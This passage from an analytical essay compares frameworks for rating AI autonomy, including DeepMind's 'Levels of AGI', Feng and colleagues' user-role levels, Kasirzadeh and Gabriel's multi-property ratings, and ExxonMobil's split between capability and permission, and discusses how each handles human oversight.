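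This objection partly carries over to the 2023 levels. Morris and colleagues allow a system to have different autonomy levels in different circumstances, but they don't rate the parts of a single task separately. An email assistant that reads freely but sends only with permission still gets a single level. Their table also makes it easy to treat the levels as a development plan, because it lists the capability that unlocks each one. Their reminder that lower levels may remain preferable helps, but readers can easily overlook it because the table is ordered from no autonomy to full autonomy.

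Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that people use the word "autonomy" to mean two different properties: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Because failure would have been so expensive, NASA let its early Mars rovers do less by themselves than they could, and a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than it can handle.

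The 2023 paper largely avoids this objection. Its capability grid roughly measures self-sufficiency and its autonomy scale roughly measures self-directedness, so unlike a single scale, it can describe both the cautious use of a strong system and the reckless use of a weak one.

But Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that it isn't always clear which of two arrangements is "higher", and the DeepMind levels still have this problem. A Consultant that writes a whole program on request does more of the work than a Collaborator that helps plan the program and writes half of it, but the Collaborator has more influence over the goal. Ranking the Collaborator higher is reasonable if goals matter most. A manager worried about programmers losing their skills might rank the Consultant higher.

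Bradshaw and colleagues are skeptical of "full autonomy" too, because no person or machine can cope with every situation. A thermostat looks autonomous in an ordinary house but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. The assumption that a level 5 AI knows when to consult people partly answers this objection, but it also makes "fully autonomous" a misleading description.

Levels of automation also have defenders. David Kaber of North Carolina State University revived the dispute when he questioned the usual frameworks in a paper that opened a journal's special issue, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied with a defense of the model he had helped create. The model describes a tradeoff in which more automation tends to improve routine performance but makes it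 harder for people to recover when the automation fails. Wickens argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the model in places and elaborating it in others.

Some of the defenders' evidence came from Kaber's own earlier work. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had people perform a simulated control task under different levels of automation. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but it improved performance only slightly. The division of work therefore has measurable effects. Because these differ by function, they favor the four-part model over a single scale.

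They found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, which casts doubt on the idea that a Collaborator is a step up from a Consultant. People may find it much easier to plan with a modern language model than with the software in a 1990s simulation, but "Levels of AGI" includes no experiment showing that they do.

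Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's criticism. They wrote that predictions from level-based models often fail to match what happens in complex workplaces, and urged researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of constrained, artificial tasks. The same advice applies to the autonomy levels. For example, a study of office workers could test whether people catch fewer of an AI's mistakes when it acts as a Consultant than when it is only a Tool.

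## How have other researchers received and revised the levels?

In the month the paper appeared, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used his newsletter, Import AI, to highlight the autonomy scale and its use in defining risk. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, commented in MIT Technology Review on the definition of AGI instead. He welcomed some clarity about a term that people often use loosely.

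Some critics of the term AGI have also focused on the capability grid. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes the framework as having two target characteristics, performance and generality, and mentions human-AI interaction only as something that changes from level to level. That is a fair summary of how "Levels of AGI" defines AGI, since its definition leaves out autonomy.

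Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call the paper's approach "purportedly deflationary" because it starts from seemingly neutral aims, such as a common language for comparing models. They argue more broadly that definitions of AGI build in contestable values. A version of this criticism applies to the autonomy scale, since the word "unlock" makes greater autonomy sound like an achievement and the numbers run upward to full autonomy. Someone who thinks people should always make certain decisions, such as whether to send a person to prison, might not see moving up the scale as progress.

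### Defining autonomy by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington propose the most detailed alternative in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request and can be another AI, so their scale also covers a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent. The DeepMind levels describe only a person and an AI.

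Each of their five levels is named for the user's role. They keep the model, its tools and the computer it works on the same at every level, to show that the developer can choose the level. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The last column of the table below gives the DeepMind level whose definition seems closest.

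| User's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user keeps | Closest DeepMind level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes articles while the user runs the research | Full control of the work | 1 (Tool) or 2 (Consultant) |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then shares the work | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time | 3 (Collaborator) |
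| 3. Consultant | Leads the research and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Can pause the agent and request changes | 4 (Expert) |
| 4. Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or needs a password or sign-off | Can approve or refuse | 5 (Agent) |
| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | 5 (Agent), but unable to consult anyone |

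On Morris and colleagues' scale, a "consultant" is an AI that waits for a person to ask it something, but on Feng and colleagues' scale, it is a person whom the AI asks for advice while doing most of the work. A company that advertises a "consultant-level" product could mean either. "Collaborator" describes much the same arrangement on both scales, but it is level 3 on the first and level 2 on the second.

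The scales also differ at the top. The DeepMind level 5 agent knows when to consult people, whereas the user at Feng and colleagues' level 5, called an Observer, cannot give the agent any input. A personal assistant that runs someone's affairs but asks before spending $2,000 could count as level 5 on the DeepMind scale but would be level 4 on the other. Feng and colleagues think the risks of their level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a possible case for it in a closed test environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's input would make the result worse.

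Feng and colleagues specify which controls the user must have, filling a gap in the DeepMind definitions, which don't say who can overrule whom. A designer could use Feng and colleagues' table as a checklist.

### Can autonomy be separated from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, for instance by requiring a very capable agent to ask its user before every action. They add that powerful capabilities make effective agents possible at all autonomy levels, "not just the higher ones, as suggested by prior frameworks". They cite two such frameworks, "Levels of AGI" and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

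This criticism of Morris and colleagues is mostly unfair, since they hold that capability unlocks autonomy levels without determining them and that lower levels may remain preferable. But other readers have understood them similarly. Lassiter and Bent, for example, report them as suggesting that AI achieves higher autonomy as its capabilities progress, and leave out the qualification. The DeepMind table probably encourages this reading, because it pairs higher autonomy with higher capability almost row by row.

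Feng and colleagues disagree with the DeepMind paper about weak systems. They think an agent of modest ability can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing many sums without supervision. The DeepMind table lists no narrow systems at level 5, which is too strict for jobs like this.

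Feng and colleagues propose a test for measuring autonomy that makes the separation less clear. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent passes. Its level corresponds to the least help it needed to pass.

The test measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability as well as its design. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% when a user approves its main actions. That agent would be at level 4. If its developers switched to a better model and it then completed 82% alone, it would rise to level 5, even if they changed nothing about how it deals with users. An agent that lets people edit its plans and take over whenever they like could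 also score level 5, although the definition of that level rules out such controls.

This is a practical problem because Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" based on evaluations of this kind. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate given its model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of these. If a certifying body relied on the test alone, it might assign the same level to an agent that always asks permission and one that never does.

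Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the ability to act without external direction or control. Their scale has six levels, which they adapt from the levels of driving automation rather than from Morris and colleagues. At level 0, the AI depends entirely on its "principal", the person or group directing it. At level 3, it can do most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions. At level 4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it can do everything without oversight.

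This wording doesn't make clear how ability relates to permission. An AI that "is able to perform all tasks without oversight" might be one that could work without oversight or one that nobody oversees. The ratings are debatable for similar reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at level 3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But AlphaGo chooses every move itself, so level 4 seems to fit at least as well.

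Their main contribution is to rate autonomy alongside three other properties. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment and how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal to generating new goals without limit. Generality is how wide a range of tasks an agent can handle. They rate four systems on scales from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
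|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat them alike. The DeepMind scale also leaves open whether a fully autonomous AI chooses its own goals. The separate rating for goals helps with this, since it allows for an AI that works entirely alone on a goal someone else gave it.

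Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the DeepMind grid a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees, whereas the grid has only two values, Narrow and General. The objection also affects the autonomy scale because the unlocking table uses the same two values. Waymo's car has the highest autonomy rating of the four systems but is less general than a 2022 chatbot. It needs several related skills, such as planning routes and avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't need to translate a poem. With more grades of generality, the unlocking table could show how much breadth each kind of autonomous work requires.

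Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the five user roles for government offices and other regulated settings. They add five levels of "agency", meaning what an agent can see and change. These range from drafting text from supplied documents to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. They argue that designers can't in practice choose autonomy and agency independently, because a more autonomous agent leaves people fewer chances to correct errors and so should have less power to do damage.

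For example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries could run almost unsupervised because it can't alter any official record. Safin and Balta see much higher barriers to an agent that files contracts by itself. Their argument is mainly about the agent's reach, so it limits which levels of autonomy are sensible but doesn't refute the claim that autonomy is a design choice. They also say the model's capability limits what is achievable at any combination of autonomy and agency, which is close to what Morris and colleagues mean by unlocking.

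Safin and Balta distinguish two ways of bringing a person back into the work. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step, however confident it is, while escalation lets the agent decide when to stop and ask. Morris and colleagues rely on escalation when they assume that a level 5 agent can tell when to consult people, which works only if the agent is good at recognizing its limits. Checkpoints don't depend on that ability, so a designer could use them where the agent's judgment is poor.

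### The objection to the word "agent"

Lassiter and Bent sort autonomy scales into three groups by what the scales center on. They say Morris and colleagues' scale centers on the AI's role, Feng and colleagues' on the user's role, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's on the AI's performance of tasks.

Lassiter and Bent also object to "Agent" as the name for full autonomy. They point out, correctly, that researchers have not historically required an agent to pursue goals independently. Under a widely used definition from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. OpenAI's current definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", is more demanding but still allows a person to set the task and check the result. Feng and colleagues treat the AI as an agent at all five levels of their scale.

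The name "Agent" can also affect how people behave. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A buyer who had learned from the DeepMind scale that "agent" means full autonomy might leave a product unattended when its maker expected supervision. Morris and colleagues could fix this by renaming the level, as they did with "Virtuoso" on the capability grid, but their 2025 revision kept "Agent".

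Some measures avoid the problem of names, such as the human intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent list among their safety metrics. The rate is (1/*N*) Σ *h*ᵢ, where *N* is the number of tasks and *h*ᵢ is 1 if a supervisor had to step in during task *i* and 0 otherwise. If a supervisor steps in during 30 of 200 tasks, the rate is 15%. But a low rate could mean either that the agent seldom needs help or that the supervisor isn't paying attention.

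### Autonomy levels in company governance

Two governance proposals from 2026 carry over little of the DeepMind scale itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites "Levels of AGI" as a framework in which autonomy is "a central axis of both capability and risk". This is wrong about capability, because Morris and colleagues deliberately keep autonomy out of their capability grid. ARC itself uses the five user roles instead of the DeepMind scale.

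An assessor using their method scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether people can reverse its actions and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and so does autonomy level 5. Levels 3 and 4 are supposed to raise borderline cases from low to medium risk. But an agent is low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension, and any 2 makes it at least medium-risk, so there don't seem to be any borderline cases. The autonomy level therefore appears to affect the tier only at level 5, although human supervision still counts as one of the twelve dimensions.

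*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the oil company ExxonMobil developed for its own use. The system has one scale for what an AI can do and another for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | What the system can do | What the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns and return results | Do a single task when a person calls it |
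| 2 | Reason and advise | Make recommendations, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Act under supervision, with a way to undo or limit harm |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run an entire operation and adapt to changes | Make and carry out decisions within company policy |

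The capability level sets a ceiling on the permitted level. Reviewers then lower the permitted level if they judge the risk unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the developers have to redesign the system.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has level 4 capability, but the company permits only level 3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has level 3 capability but may only give advice, because wrongly sized equipment is hard to remove once installed in a well.

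Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil complain that existing approaches often conflate capability with authority. Morris and colleagues had already separated the two, but Zheng's team doesn't cite them, though it does cite Feng and colleagues, as well as Sheridan and Verplank's report on undersea robots. The team therefore seems to have reached a similar idea independently, perhaps because companies already make this distinction when they manage staff. A junior engineer, for example, may be able to approve a purchase but still need a manager's signature.

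The DeepMind table uses capability to forecast which arrangements will succeed, while ExxonMobil uses it to limit what reviewers may authorize. Within that limit, reviewers decide based on the particular job. This gives managers a procedure to follow, which "Levels of AGI" doesn't. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation across more applications to future work, so it is unknown whether the procedure prevents accidents.

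### Google DeepMind's later framework

Morris, Dafoe and Legg also worked on DeepMind's March 2026 framework for measuring progress toward AGI. In it, Burnell and colleagues describe "Levels of AGI" as a first step but don't include an autonomy scale. They propose testing AI on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

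The omission doesn't imply that DeepMind has rejected the autonomy levels. The new framework follows the 2023 paper's principle of measuring potential, not deployment. Burnell and colleagues leave it to other work to fully describe a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks and how it deals with people. They also insist that developers test a system on the work it will do before deploying it.

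One of the ten faculties is metacognition, which Morris and colleagues thought an AI might need at autonomy levels 3 to 5. A poor result on the metacognition tests would be a good reason not to let a system work alone, but Burnell and colleagues don't propose a score at which working alone would be safe.
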